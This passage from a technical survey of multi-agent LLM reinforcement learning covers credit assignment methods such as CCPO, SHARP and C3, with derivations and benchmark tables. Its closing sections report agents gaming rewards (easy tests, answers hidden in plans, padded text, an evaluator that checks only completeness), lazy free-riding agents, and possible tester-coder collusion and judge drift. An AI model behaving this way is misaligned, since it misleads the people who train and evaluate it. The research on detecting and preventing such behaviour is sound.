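None of these papers compares all three options for a planner that decides how often its sub-agents run. The closest results come from the fixed search pipelines. CoSearch gained little from training its ranker in addition to its search agent, and training only the query rewriter in MHGPO produced most of the team's gain. If planners resemble that rewriter, Moonshot may lose little by freezing its sub-agents. But a rewriter acts once per question, while a planner depends on its sub-agents' replies throughout the run.

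## Estimating what each agent contributed

In M-GRPO, a search worker's reward depends partly on a judge's evaluation of its work. A more direct way to value an agent's output is to compute its counterfactual credit, which is the difference between the team's actual result and the result with that one output replaced or removed.

In a chain of agents, testing how one agent's output affects the outcome requires generating new text. Suppose a planner's plan leads a solver to the right answer. Deleting the plan afterwards changes nothing, because the solver has already answered. The training program has to go back to the point before the solver answered, remove or replace the plan, and let the solver answer again. The earlier text, the other agents' weights and the workflow stay fixed, but every later agent whose input changes has to write its output again.

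### Removing an output or drawing a new one

The program can delete an agent's output, which measures whether the team needs the agent. Alternatively, it can have the same agent write new outputs for the same prompt and average their results, which measures whether the original output was better than what the agent usually writes. Ben-Gal and Tong call the first rule removal and the second retention.

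The router in the earlier example delivers agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. Suppose agent 2's answer is right and agent 1 is right 60% of the time. If agent 1 answers again, the team's expected reward is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.68$.

| Agent 1's answer | Team's expected reward | Credit by removal | Credit by redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 1.0 | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 | 1.0 − 0.68 = +0.32 |
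| wrong | 0.2 | 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8 | 0.2 − 0.68 = −0.48 |

Both rules score the right answer 0.8 higher than the wrong one. Their scores differ by a constant 0.32, which, like any other baseline, does not change the average update.

Removal doesn't work for an agent the team needs to produce an answer. For example, removing the solver from a planner-solver team leaves no answer to grade. Scoring the missing answer as zero doesn't help, because the solver's credit then equals the shared reward. Redrawing an agent's output works even for agents that the pipeline can't run without.

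### Credit in a team that succeeds only together

An agent's leave-one-out credit is the full team's reward minus the team's reward without that agent. Suppose two agents earn a reward of 1 together and 0 if either is missing. Each agent's credit is then 1 − 0 = 1, so the credits add up to 2.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the reward exactly among the agents. Each agent's share is the amount it adds to the reward when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join.

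| Order of joining | Added by agent 1 | Added by agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, then agent 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 2, then agent 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If either agent could succeed alone, each would get a leave-one-out credit of 0, because the team would still succeed without it. Each agent's Shapley value would still be 0.5.

For a set $N$ of $n$ agents, with $v(S)$ as the result of a group $S$, agent $i$'s Shapley value is

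$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

An exact calculation needs the result of every possible group, which means 1,024 groups for ten agents.

Ben-Gal and Tong prove that when agents interact, one number per agent cannot account for the value of every group. For example, if two agents are each worth 0 alone but 1 together, their numbers would both have to be 0, and these add up to 0, not 1. An agent's contribution depends on which other agents are present, and the Shapley value averages the contribution over these cases.

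That average can push training in the wrong direction. Suppose agent 1 can write either a complete solution or a partial one for agent 2 to finish, and agent 2 always fails on its own.

| Agent 1 writes | Success alone | Success with agent 2 | Leave-one-out credit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a complete solution | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| a partial solution | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

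The team does better with partial solutions, but the Shapley value favours complete ones because half of it comes from how well agent 1 does alone. With removal, Ben-Gal and Tong guarantee the correct gradient only for leave-one-out credit, which starts from the real team's result. With redrawing, Shapley values also keep the correct gradient.

### CCPO removes the planner

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, apply removal to a team for mathematics. A Thinker writes intermediate reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. Their method, CCPO, runs the team $N$ times on each question and also has the Solver answer $N$ times without the Thinker. The Thinker's raw credit in rollout $j$ is

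$$\Delta^{(j)} = R_{\text{team}}^{(j)} - R_{\text{solo}}^{(j)}.$$

CCPO rescales this difference with running statistics, squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and then normalizes it within the question as GRPO does. The Solver has no removal credit. Its reward mixes the team's result with the solo result, giving the team's result more weight if the Thinker has helped in the past. With $N = 4$, each question requires 12 outputs instead of 8.

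Normalizing within each question undoes much of the benefit of subtracting the solo result. The Solver's solo success rate is the same for every plan on a question, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. The solo answers then contribute only random variation, which has nothing to do with the plans they are paired with. Suppose all four team rollouts succeed and the four solo answers are right, wrong, right and wrong. The differences are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the second and fourth plans become more likely and the other two less likely. With a shared reward, GRPO would leave the probabilities of all four plans unchanged.

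Subtracting the solo result can add a lot of noise. If the team succeeds 70% of the time and the Solver alone succeeds 50% of the time, the variance of the signal rises from 0.21 to 0.46 before rescaling. Li and colleagues prove that the subtraction can lower the variance, but they compare it with a baseline of zero, not with GRPO's group mean.

The table compares shared reward with CCPO, both trained with GRPO. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

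| Model | MATH500 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 → 61.0 | 20.0 → 35.0 | 43.9 → 41.6 | 13.6 → 14.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 → 53.4 | 25.0 → 35.0 | 38.7 → 39.5 | 16.5 → 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 → 77.6 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 24.6 → 26.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 → 79.4 | 42.5 → 52.5 | 58.7 → 57.4 | 26.8 → 27.9 |

On MATH500, CCPO beats a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 of the 500 questions. Qwen3-4B trained with CCPO scores 33 points higher than an untrained team, but a shared reward alone provides all but 1.4 of those points. On AMC23, the two methods differ by four to six of the 40 questions. On AIME25, CCPO did worse with both models that have scores there, by one question with one model and two with the other.

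Li and colleagues also trained two teams with GSPO, the GRPO variant that clips whole outputs, and a third in which the two agents start from different models. CCPO scored higher than shared reward in seven of these 15 comparisons, lower in five and the same in three. Each result comes from a single run, and CCPO used more computation than the baseline. Most of the differences are small, and Li and colleagues advise caution about small differences.

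A second method in the paper, SEPO, has the agents rate themselves and each other instead of using solo rollouts. The ratings only adjust a reward of +1 or −1 for the final answer. On MATH500 with GSPO, SEPO beat shared reward by 1.4 points for one team and 0.2 for another, and tied for the third.

### SHARP removes one worker at a time

*Who Deserves the Reward?* applies removal to a planner that calls search and coding workers, all played by one Qwen3-8B model. Its method, SHARP, gives agent $m$ the reward

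$$R_m = 0.9\,R_{\text{team}} + 0.9\,C_m + 0.1\,V_m.$$

$R_{\text{team}}$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. $V_m$ measures the validity of the agent's tool calls. For a worker, $C_m$ is the team's reward minus the reward with that worker's contribution masked. The method's name refers to the Shapley value, but $C_m$ is leave-one-out credit. In the two-agent example above, it would give each agent 1 instead of the Shapley value of 0.5.

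If all of a worker's tool calls are valid, it can earn these rewards:

| Final answer | Final answer without the worker | $C_m$ | Worker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | +1 | 1.9 |
| right | right | 0 | 1.0 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0.1 |
| wrong | right | −1 | −0.8 |

In one published example, a question asked what percentage of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi by 1931. A search worker found the right figure, 92%. With the worker's reply masked, the planner guessed 85%, so the worker earned full credit. Another question asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly replied that no formal parties existed then. With that reply masked, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", which was evidently the answer the grader counted as correct. Because counterfactual credit can't correct a faulty answer key, it counts the worker as harmful here.

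The planner's $C_m$ is a multiple of the average positive credit among its workers. Useless calls lower this average, which discourages the planner from making them. But the planner also gets a higher reward for a correct answer that depends on a worker than for one it could have given alone, although the team succeeds either way. This part of the reward isn't the team's reward minus a baseline, so it can change the objective the planner learns to maximize.

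The fairest comparison is with MATPO, which gives the whole team one reward. Both systems use Qwen3-8B, and the scores are percentages.

| Test set | MATPO | SHARP | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 47.00 | 50.76 | 3.76 |
| GAIA-text | 31.65 | 33.70 | 2.05 |
| WebWalkerQA | 7.47 | 8.50 | 1.03 |
| FRAMES | 37.10 | 37.29 | 0.19 |
| Average | 30.81 | 32.56 | 1.75 |

The abstract reports a 14.05% improvement over multi-agent baselines. This is a relative gain over the average of four systems, one of them untrained. The relative gain over MATPO is 5.7%. The largest margin is on MuSiQue, which was the source of the training questions and has a test set of 200 questions.

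Besides using removal credit, SHARP differs from MATPO by normalizing rewards separately for each agent and adding the validity term. The ablations suggest that removal credit matters on MuSiQue, where accuracy was 47.0% without it, 47.6% with credit for the planner only, 48.0% with credit for the workers only and 50.8% with both.

Computing each worker's credit requires the team to finish the task again without that worker, which raised the time per training batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds on 64 GPUs. But the trained team wrote about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100. Comparing the runs with and without each worker also showed that, after training, 13.0% of worker calls turned a wrong answer into a right one and 4.4% did the reverse. The other 82.6% did not change whether the answer was right, so they received zero credit.

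### C3 redraws a message and reruns the rest

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses redrawing instead of removal. It is a later version of the paper that introduced C3, *Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in LLM Collaboration*, which Zhang's survey of trained teams dates to March 2026. The later version cites work from August 2026 and adds an author, but keeps the method's name, the two-agent team and the main result.

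C3 stops at a point where an agent is about to write, samples $n$ alternative messages for the same prompt, and lets the team finish the task $c$ times after each. With $\hat{Q}_j$ as the average result after message $j$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne j}\hat{Q}_k.$$

(In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang describes C3 differently, with a default message in place of the original and a language model that guesses the outcome. In the paper, the team actually runs to the end.)

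In the training experiments, a Reasoner writes two plans per question and an Actor writes four answers for each plan. Suppose three answers for plan A and one for plan B are right. If the agents shared a reward and the baseline were the average of all eight results, every right answer would get +0.5 and every wrong one −0.5.

| | Plan's advantage | Right answer's advantage | Wrong answer's advantage |
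|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, 3 of 4 right | +0.50 | +0.33 | −1.00 |
| Plan B, 1 of 4 right | −0.50 | +1.00 | −0.33 |

C3 credits each answer by comparing it with other answers to the same plan, so the Actor isn't rewarded or penalized for the plan's quality. Its branching resembles MALT's search tree, but C3 trains on rollouts from the current agents and uses the results directly as advantages.

This arrangement needs no extra rollouts. Two plans and eight answers make 10 messages for eight final results, whereas eight independent runs take 16. However, the team tries only two plans per question. Crediting every agent in a long chain takes much more computation. Four alternatives at each of ten steps, with four continuations each, require up to 160 partial runs.

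A rerun is exact only if the program restores everything that affects what happens next, including any database an agent has edited. Truly random components, such as a tool with variable output, add noise but no bias if the program resamples them.

Chen, Sun and colleagues also prove that removal adds the same offset, like the 0.32 in the router example, to the credit of every alternative message at a given step. The offset doesn't change how the alternatives rank, and more rollouts don't shrink it, but it distorts comparisons of credit between agents or steps.

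### How reliable the reruns are

To check how accurately C3 assigns credit, Chen, Sun and colleagues ranked alternative messages by their average reward over 16 new continuations each. C3's ranking, which used four continuations per message, correlated at 0.69 with this reference ranking, close to the 0.73 correlation between two reference rankings made the same way. A value model trained on the same rollouts reached only 0.29, and it was still less accurate than C3 when given four times as many rollouts.

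These figures are for a two-agent team. If $B_u$ is the number of rollouts spent at one step and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the results after a given message, the rollout noise in an advantage has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B_u(n-1)}.$$

The formula has no term for the number of agents, and measured noise was 0.90 to 1.07 times the predicted noise in teams with 2 to 10 steps. But a longer chain can still make credit estimates useless, because the first message may have little effect on the result. The table shows how much the true values of alternative first messages vary, how noisy the estimates of those values are with four continuations, and how closely the rankings from two halves of the continuations match.

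| Team | Variance of true values | Noise variance | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-agent chain | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| 3-agent chain | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| 5-agent chain | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| 10-agent chain | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

In the 10-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem. Its alternatives are almost equally good, so their ranking is close to random even though the estimates are unbiased.

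### What C3 gained over a shared reward

The main experiment trains Qwen3-4B as a two-agent team on mathematics problems, with answers limited to 512 tokens. MAGRPO is the shared-reward method. All three methods use eight rollouts per question, and scores are percentages averaged over five training runs.

| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | CMATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 3.3 | 95.3 | 92.9 |
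| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 5.3 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 8.0 | 96.3 | 93.4 |

C3's lead of 8.3 points over MAGRPO on MATH500 is statistically clear and larger than any lead CCPO had on that test set. But much of it may come from learning to finish within 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained model already scored 88.5%, while C3 scored 89.5% and MAGRPO 89.0%. At the same limit, C3 averaged 65.3% over four test sets, compared with 64.0% for MAGRPO and 63.0% for the untrained model. These results come from one training run per method. MAGRPO later diverged and fell to 1.9% on MATH500, so its scores here are from an earlier checkpoint.

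In the longer setting, C3 used 120 million training tokens, compared with 192 million for MAPPO and 214 million for MAGRPO. MAGRPO's answers grew to the maximum length after it diverged. In a three-agent team with the shorter limit, C3 used 40% fewer tokens than MAGRPO and again scored highest on MATH500.

### Contribution signals can only lower noise

The rule about baselines from the analysis of shared rewards also covers counterfactual credit. Ben-Gal and Tong state it as a lemma. Let $\psi_i$ be the score of agent $i$'s output $a_i$, $h$ the text it has read, and $b_i$ a baseline. Then

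$$\mathbb{E}[b_i \mid h, a_i] = \mathbb{E}[b_i \mid h] \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\psi_i(R - b_i)\big] = \nabla_{\theta_i}J.$$

Subtracting a baseline from the shared reward leaves an agent's average update unchanged, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on that agent's own output. The team's result without the agent meets this condition, and so does the team's average result over redrawn outputs from the agent. Even an inaccurate estimate of either baseline keeps the gradient correct on average if it meets the same condition. Since the agents are still trained toward the same goal, this kind of credit can help only by making their updates less noisy.

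The noise has three parts. Write the agent's signal as $X = \bar{R} - b + \zeta$, where $\bar{R}$ is the expected reward once this agent and those working in parallel with it have written, $b$ depends only on the earlier text and the parallel agents' outputs, and $\zeta$ is random error that averages zero. Let $\omega_i$ be the squared size of the score, and $\bar{\omega}_i$ its average for the given earlier text. The total variance of the update is

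$$\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\psi_i X) = \underbrace{\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\psi_i(\bar{R} - b^*)\big)}_{\text{floor}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\bar{\omega}_i(b - b^*)^2\big]}_{\text{baseline mismatch}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\omega_i\zeta^2\big]}_{\text{estimation noise}}.$$

Here $b^*$ is the best baseline, the expected reward given the other agents' outputs, weighted by $\omega_i$. No signal of this form can go below the floor. The second part grows with the distance between the chosen baseline and $b^*$. The third contains the randomness of the router and later agents, plus any error in estimating the credit.

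Whether removal lowers the noise can differ from agent to agent. Take the router with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 again, and suppose that each agent is right half the time, independently of the other, and that every score has size 1. The table splits up the mean squared signal. (The formula subtracts the squared gradient from the floor, but that amount is the same for every signal an agent might use.)

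| Agent | Signal | Floor | Mismatch | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shared reward minus 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 1 | exact removal credit | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 2 | shared reward minus 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 2 | exact removal credit | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |

Removal takes away agent 1's luck, the source of most of the noise in agent 2's updates. But it makes agent 1's own updates noisier, even though the credit is exact, because it replaces a good baseline with one that depends heavily on whether agent 2 happened to be right.

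### When the estimate is noisier than the reward

In a routed team, only the delivered answer receives a grade, so the program has to estimate what the other answers would have earned. Ben-Gal and Tong start from a model's prediction $\hat{\mu}_j$ for answer $j$ and correct it whenever the router picks that answer:

$$\hat{R}_j = \hat{\mu}_j + \frac{\mathbf{1}[\text{answer } j \text{ picked}]}{p_j}\,(R - \hat{\mu}_j).$$

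Dividing by $p_j$, the probability that the router picks the answer, makes the estimate right on average, but single estimates can be far off when $p_j$ is small. Suppose the model predicts 0.6 for an answer that the router has a 5% chance of picking. If the router picks the answer and it is wrong, the estimate is $0.6 - 0.6/0.05 = -11.4$. If it is right, the estimate is 8.6.

They measured the effect with three Llama-3.2-3B agents answering GSM8K problems. The table gives the mean squared size of an agent's update, divided by its value under shared reward on the same rollouts. A ratio below 1 means the updates are less noisy than under shared reward.

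| Signal | After 25 updates | After 150 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact removal credit, from grading every answer | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Estimated removal credit | 1.90 | 15.4 |
| Hybrid signal | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Reward for the selected agent only | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The estimate got worse because the router became more confident during training and gave most answers a small probability. The hybrid signal drops the correction from the baseline, where it makes the estimate worse, and keeps it where the division cancels. The signal predicts whether an answer is right from the share of the other answers that agree with it. When it used the router's learned predictions instead, it was slightly noisier than shared reward, at 1.10.

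Less noise didn't improve the three-agent team. Over seven runs of 500 updates, mean accuracy rose by 4.6 points with shared reward, 3.4 with estimated removal credit and 3.3 with the hybrid. These differences were too small to distinguish the signals. All four predictions that Ben-Gal and Tong had preregistered for this training failed.

They then built teams of nine, in which each agent's shared reward also depended on the luck of the eight others. Three agents stayed untrained. The other six were three copies of each of two roles, and each copy in a role learned from a different signal. The router picked answers at random, so no selection probability fell below one in nine. This kept noise in the estimated removal credit low and also removed the bias of rewarding only the selected agent. Like the hybrid, the estimate used agreement between answers as its prediction.

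The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points. Each number in brackets is how many copies ended more than five points below the untrained agent.

| Learning rate | Shared reward | Selected agent only | Removal credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 (0 of 10) | +2.1 (0 of 10) | +4.6 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 (0 of 10) | +6.5 (0 of 10) | +4.9 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 (4 of 10) | +2.4 (1 of 10) | +8.3 (0 of 10) |
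| 0.00004 | −45.2 (6 of 6) | −10.9 (3 of 6) | −7.5 (3 of 6) |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 (6 of 6) | −56.0 (6 of 6) | −49.7 (5 of 6) |

The planned test covered the three lowest rates. The copy trained on removal credit beat the shared-reward copy in 24 of 30 comparisons, which would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.000075). With each method at its best rate, removal credit gained 5.5 points more than shared reward, though the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 20. Removal credit also beat rewarding only the selected agent in 21 of 30 comparisons, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071).

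The nine-agent result shows that removing team-mates' luck can speed up learning when that luck is large. But the agents didn't read one another's text, and because the router was random, no agent could affect what the others earned. A planner and a solver depend on each other far more. Ben-Gal and Tong tested only routed teams, with one 3-billion-parameter model and one training dataset, and left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When they added it, the hybrid signal became 1.92 times as noisy as shared reward. CCPO and SHARP both use that division, so these tests don't show that their credit makes training less noisy.

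## What agents learn from their team-mates

Joint training changes both how agents interact and how often the team succeeds. An agent may specialize in its role, leave the work to a team-mate or come to depend on one partner's habits. How far it can specialize depends partly on whether it has its own weights.

### Shared and separate weights

*UnityMAS-O* (2026), a framework for training teams, allows all roles to share one model, each role to have its own, or groups of related roles to share one. Giving each role its own model allows the most specialization but needs more memory and computation.

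In AT-GRPO, Zhao, Hu and colleagues start every role from the same base model. Let $D_i$ be the outputs collected from agent $i$, together with their advantages. With shared weights, the trainer pools the outputs of all $N$ agents and makes one update. With separate weights, it updates each agent only on that agent's outputs:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, D_1 \cup \dots \cup D_N) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_i} \mathcal{L}(\theta_i;\, D_i).$$

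Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative of the clipped objective and $\eta$ is the step size. A model shared between roles learns from more text, but an update that improves one role can make another worse.

The table gives AT-GRPO's results with both arrangements, in percent of problems solved.

| Test set | 1.7B, shared | 1.7B, separate | 8B, shared | 8B, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
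| Sokoban | 10.0 | 11.5 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path | 96.0 | 97.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.9 | 24.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| APPS | 17.6 | 18.6 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
| CodeContests | 4.8 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME24 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| AIME25 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 35.2 | 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 39.6 | 35.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

Zhao, Hu and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on the task. Writing programs and writing tests are different skills, so separate weights should help in coding. In mathematics both agents have to reason, so each may benefit from the other's training data. The coding results fit this view, since separate weights were never worse. (The reported average gain of 3.05 points for the 1.7B model leaves out APPS. Over all three coding sets it is 2.4.)

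The mathematics results fit less well. The small model scored 2.1 points higher on average with shared weights, but the large model scored 3.9 points higher with separate weights. On OlympiadBench, the only one of the three sets with more than 30 questions, the advantage of sharing shrank from 4.4 points to 0.2. Feng and colleagues found the opposite pattern in mathematics with Dr. MAS, where separate weights were 2.1 points better for a 4B model and shared weights were 1.6 points better for an 8B one. Neither the task nor the model size reliably predicts which arrangement works better.

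The length of training also matters. Park, Cho and Lee compared a shared adapter with separate ones for DAC's searcher and generator. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. The shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, but the separate ones overtook it and kept extending their lead. The researchers suggest that the roles learn from each other at first and interfere with each other later.

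*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares shared and separate adapters in three kinds of team, trained on mathematics and code at three model sizes. In the Voting team, three voters answer a question independently and an aggregator writes the final answer. Separate adapters scored higher than shared ones in all six Voting comparisons, by 0.2 to 8.8 points, although the researchers treat differences below about 2 points as ties.

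The trainer used by Zeng, Wu and colleagues averages the loss over the tokens of each output. If a voter writes 4,000 tokens and the aggregator writes 100, each aggregator token counts 40 times as much as each voter token. With a shared adapter, short outputs like the aggregator's therefore have a disproportionate effect on the update, and the voters learn slowly. When the researchers changed this weighting, the shared adapter learned as fast as separate ones and reached the same peak. Some of the apparent benefit of specialization may therefore come from how the trainer weights long and short outputs.

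In the setup with separate adapters, the three voters shared one adapter, which took three optimizer steps per training step, one for each voter. After the team's accuracy peaked, it could fall, and the adapter's outputs could become more random. Merging the three optimizer steps into one delayed the decline.

### Swapping trained roles

In the Plan-Path experiment described earlier, swapping the two trained models' roles lowered the team's score to 6%, below the untrained team's 10%. According to Zhao, Hu and colleagues, one agent had learned to write correct search algorithms, and the other to interpret the results and correct the final list of moves. The swap confirms that the two had specialised. But it gave each model a job it had never practised, so it doesn't show how either would do in its own job with a new partner.

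The CoRAG experiment comes closer to that test, because it paired a trained agent with an untrained one by restoring one original component at a time. Accuracy fell by only one to five points, so each trained component still worked without its trained partner. A reranker only changes which document the generator reads, so the two had little opportunity to develop conventions that worked only between them.

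### Free riding under a shared reward

An agent that contributes nothing receives the same shared reward as the agent that does the work. Zhang lists this free riding among five recurring failures in trained teams.

A plain policy gradient doesn't actively encourage an agent to leave the work to its team-mates. Suppose a planner writes out a full solution, and the solver can either copy it or check it. If both choices succeed equally often, the updates that favour one or the other cancel on average. If checking raises the success rate from 75% to 76%, the average update favours checking. However, this signal is very weak, because the average reward differs by only 0.01, while the reward of a single rollout has a standard deviation of about 0.43. A small bias elsewhere in the training rule can outweigh it.

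Zeng, Wu and colleagues graded each agent's own answer and found that agents were rewarded for wrong and unfinished answers whenever the team's final answer was right. They then trained a Voting team in which each voter was rewarded only for its own answer, but these voters were still less accurate than a model trained alone. The shared reward did not originally cause this gap, though it widened it late in training.

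### The reasoning agent that stopped contributing

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies laziness in the version of ReMA where a planner and a reasoning agent exchange several messages and every turn in a rollout gets the same advantage. In a published example, the reasoning agent returned blank replies at intermediate steps, so the planner had to do the work, and the team got the answer wrong.

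To measure laziness, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one message and compared its predictions for the next message with and without the block. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, so a small divergence means that the blocked message had little influence.

| Team, Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning agent's influence | MATH500 accuracy (%) |
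|---|---|---|
| Untrained | substantial | 75.0 |
| Trained with ReMA | far below the planner's | 74.4 |
| ReMA, with a prompt against trivial replies | higher, but below the untrained level | 75.6 |
| Trained with the researchers' remedy | rises during training | 78.4 |

During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by only 0.6 points, or three of 500 questions.

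Influence is an imperfect measure of useful work, since a misleading message can change the next one a great deal and a correct confirmation may change it very little. But it does suit the case where the reasoning agent merely repeats the planner, because blocking the repetition has little effect when the planner's original text is still visible.

Zhang, Li and colleagues trace the laziness to a detail of ReMA's objective, which divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the rollout. If $Z_t$ is the gradient from turn $t$ before this division and $T$ is the number of turns, the turn contributes

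$$g_t = \frac{Z_t}{T}.$$

Compare a short ending with $T_S$ turns and a long one with $T_L$ turns that start from the same text and earn the same reward. Their theorem states that the short ending has the larger gradient at turn $t$ if

$$\frac{\lVert Z_t^L \rVert}{\lVert Z_t^S \rVert} < \frac{T_L}{T_S}.$$

If two gradients are the same size before being divided by the number of turns, a two-turn ending gets an update three times as large as a six-turn one. Early in training, rollouts with lazy behaviour had fewer turns, so the researchers conclude that the division reinforces this behaviour.

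The theorem supports only half of this conclusion. Dividing by a smaller number makes penalties larger as well as rewards, so when both endings fail, the shorter one is penalized more, not less as Zhang, Li and colleagues write. The table shows the effect when both endings are equally likely to succeed from the same starting text.

| Team's prospects at the start of the ending | Average advantage | Push on a two-turn ending | Push on a six-turn ending |
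|---|---|---|---|
| better than the question's average | +0.4 | +0.20 | +0.07 |
| worse than the question's average | −0.4 | −0.20 | −0.07 |

The division therefore favours short endings when the team is doing well and long ones when it is doing badly. This could still produce laziness, because a planner that has already found a good solution puts the team in the first row. But the theorem doesn't show that training favours fewer turns overall.

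Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes. It removes the division by the number of turns. It also adds a reward for influence, found by deleting a message and measuring how the probability of the next one changes. A single measurement could depend on the wording, so the program averages it over messages with similar meaning from different rollouts. (As printed, the formula gives a helpful message a negative value, so the program presumably reverses the sign.)

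The third change lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier replies and start again. When the final answer is right, a restart earns +1 if hiding the earlier replies makes that answer more likely and −1 if hiding them makes it less likely. When the final answer is wrong, the signs are reversed. The influence and restart signals are each added to the outcome advantage with a weight of 0.1.

The scores below are accuracy averaged over seven mathematics sets.

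| Model | Untrained team | Single agent, GRPO | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.24 | 55.08 | 51.97 | 58.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.41 | 58.05 | 57.24 | 62.49 |

Dr. MAMR beat ReMA by 5.3 to 6.5 points and the trained single agent by 3.4 to 4.4. On the 7B model, Dr. MAMR's training also stayed stable, while ReMA's reward dropped to zero after 150 steps.

All three changes seem to help. On OlympiadBench, the 7B team scored 52.34% with the full method. Restoring the division by turns lowered this to 47.85%, removing the influence reward to 45.31%, and removing restarts to 50.58%. This comparison measures accuracy rather than laziness, so it supports the remedy more directly than the explanation. The reasoning agent's influence rose under Dr. MAMR, but this was expected because the training rewards influence. There appears to be no published reply or independent test of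 the remedy.

### Higher scores without better work

Agents can raise their reward without improving their work. CURE's testers did this by writing easy tests, ReMA's planner by hiding answers in its plans, and MAPoRL's debaters by padding their text. In all three cases, the reward could rise even when the final answer was wrong.

A reward for correct final answers prevents this at the level of the team, but an agent can still learn a much simpler job than its role name suggests. In Zeng, Wu and colleagues' Eval-Opt team, a generator answers and an evaluator accepts the answer or sends it back, with at most three attempts in mathematics. After training with separate adapters, the 1.7B evaluator had learned to check whether an answer was complete rather than correct. It sent back 683 of 756 wrong first answers that had hit the length limit, but only 2 of the 99 wrong first answers that were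 finished.

An evaluator that approves every finished answer may be responding correctly to a shared reward, given how little it can detect. If no unfinished answer counted as right, about 85% of the finished first answers were right. Suppose the evaluator can't tell which ones, and a revision would repair 20% of the wrong answers but spoil 5% of the right ones. Sending every finished answer back would then repair $0.15 \times 0.2 = 0.03$ of them and spoil $0.85 \times 0.05 \approx 0.04$, so the team would do better if the evaluator approved them all.

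Evidence for active collusion is weaker. If a coder and a tester shared a reward for programs that pass the tester's own tests, both would gain from tests that any program can pass. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single model playing both roles will write such tests for its own code if it can read that code. The paper's comparison with a one-model system doesn't test this, because the tester in that system sees only the question. Zhang also warns that a judge from the same model family as the agents can drift along with them until its scores carry no information. Most of the countermeasures in his survey detect this drift rather than prevent it.

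Code-A1 gives the two roles separate models and opposing rewards. The coder earns more when its program passes tests, and the tester earns more when the program fails them. In the simplest case, the tester's reward is

$$R_{\text{test}} = 0.5\,V + 0.5\,(1 - P),$$

where $V$ is the share of its tests that are valid and $P$ is the share of the checked tests that the program passes. Five valid tests that the program passes earn 0.5, and five valid tests of which it fails two earn 0.7. The training program checks the tests against a reference solution, so the tester can't win by demanding wrong outputs. It also stores tests that the coder has failed and uses them again later, which keeps old faults from returning unnoticed.

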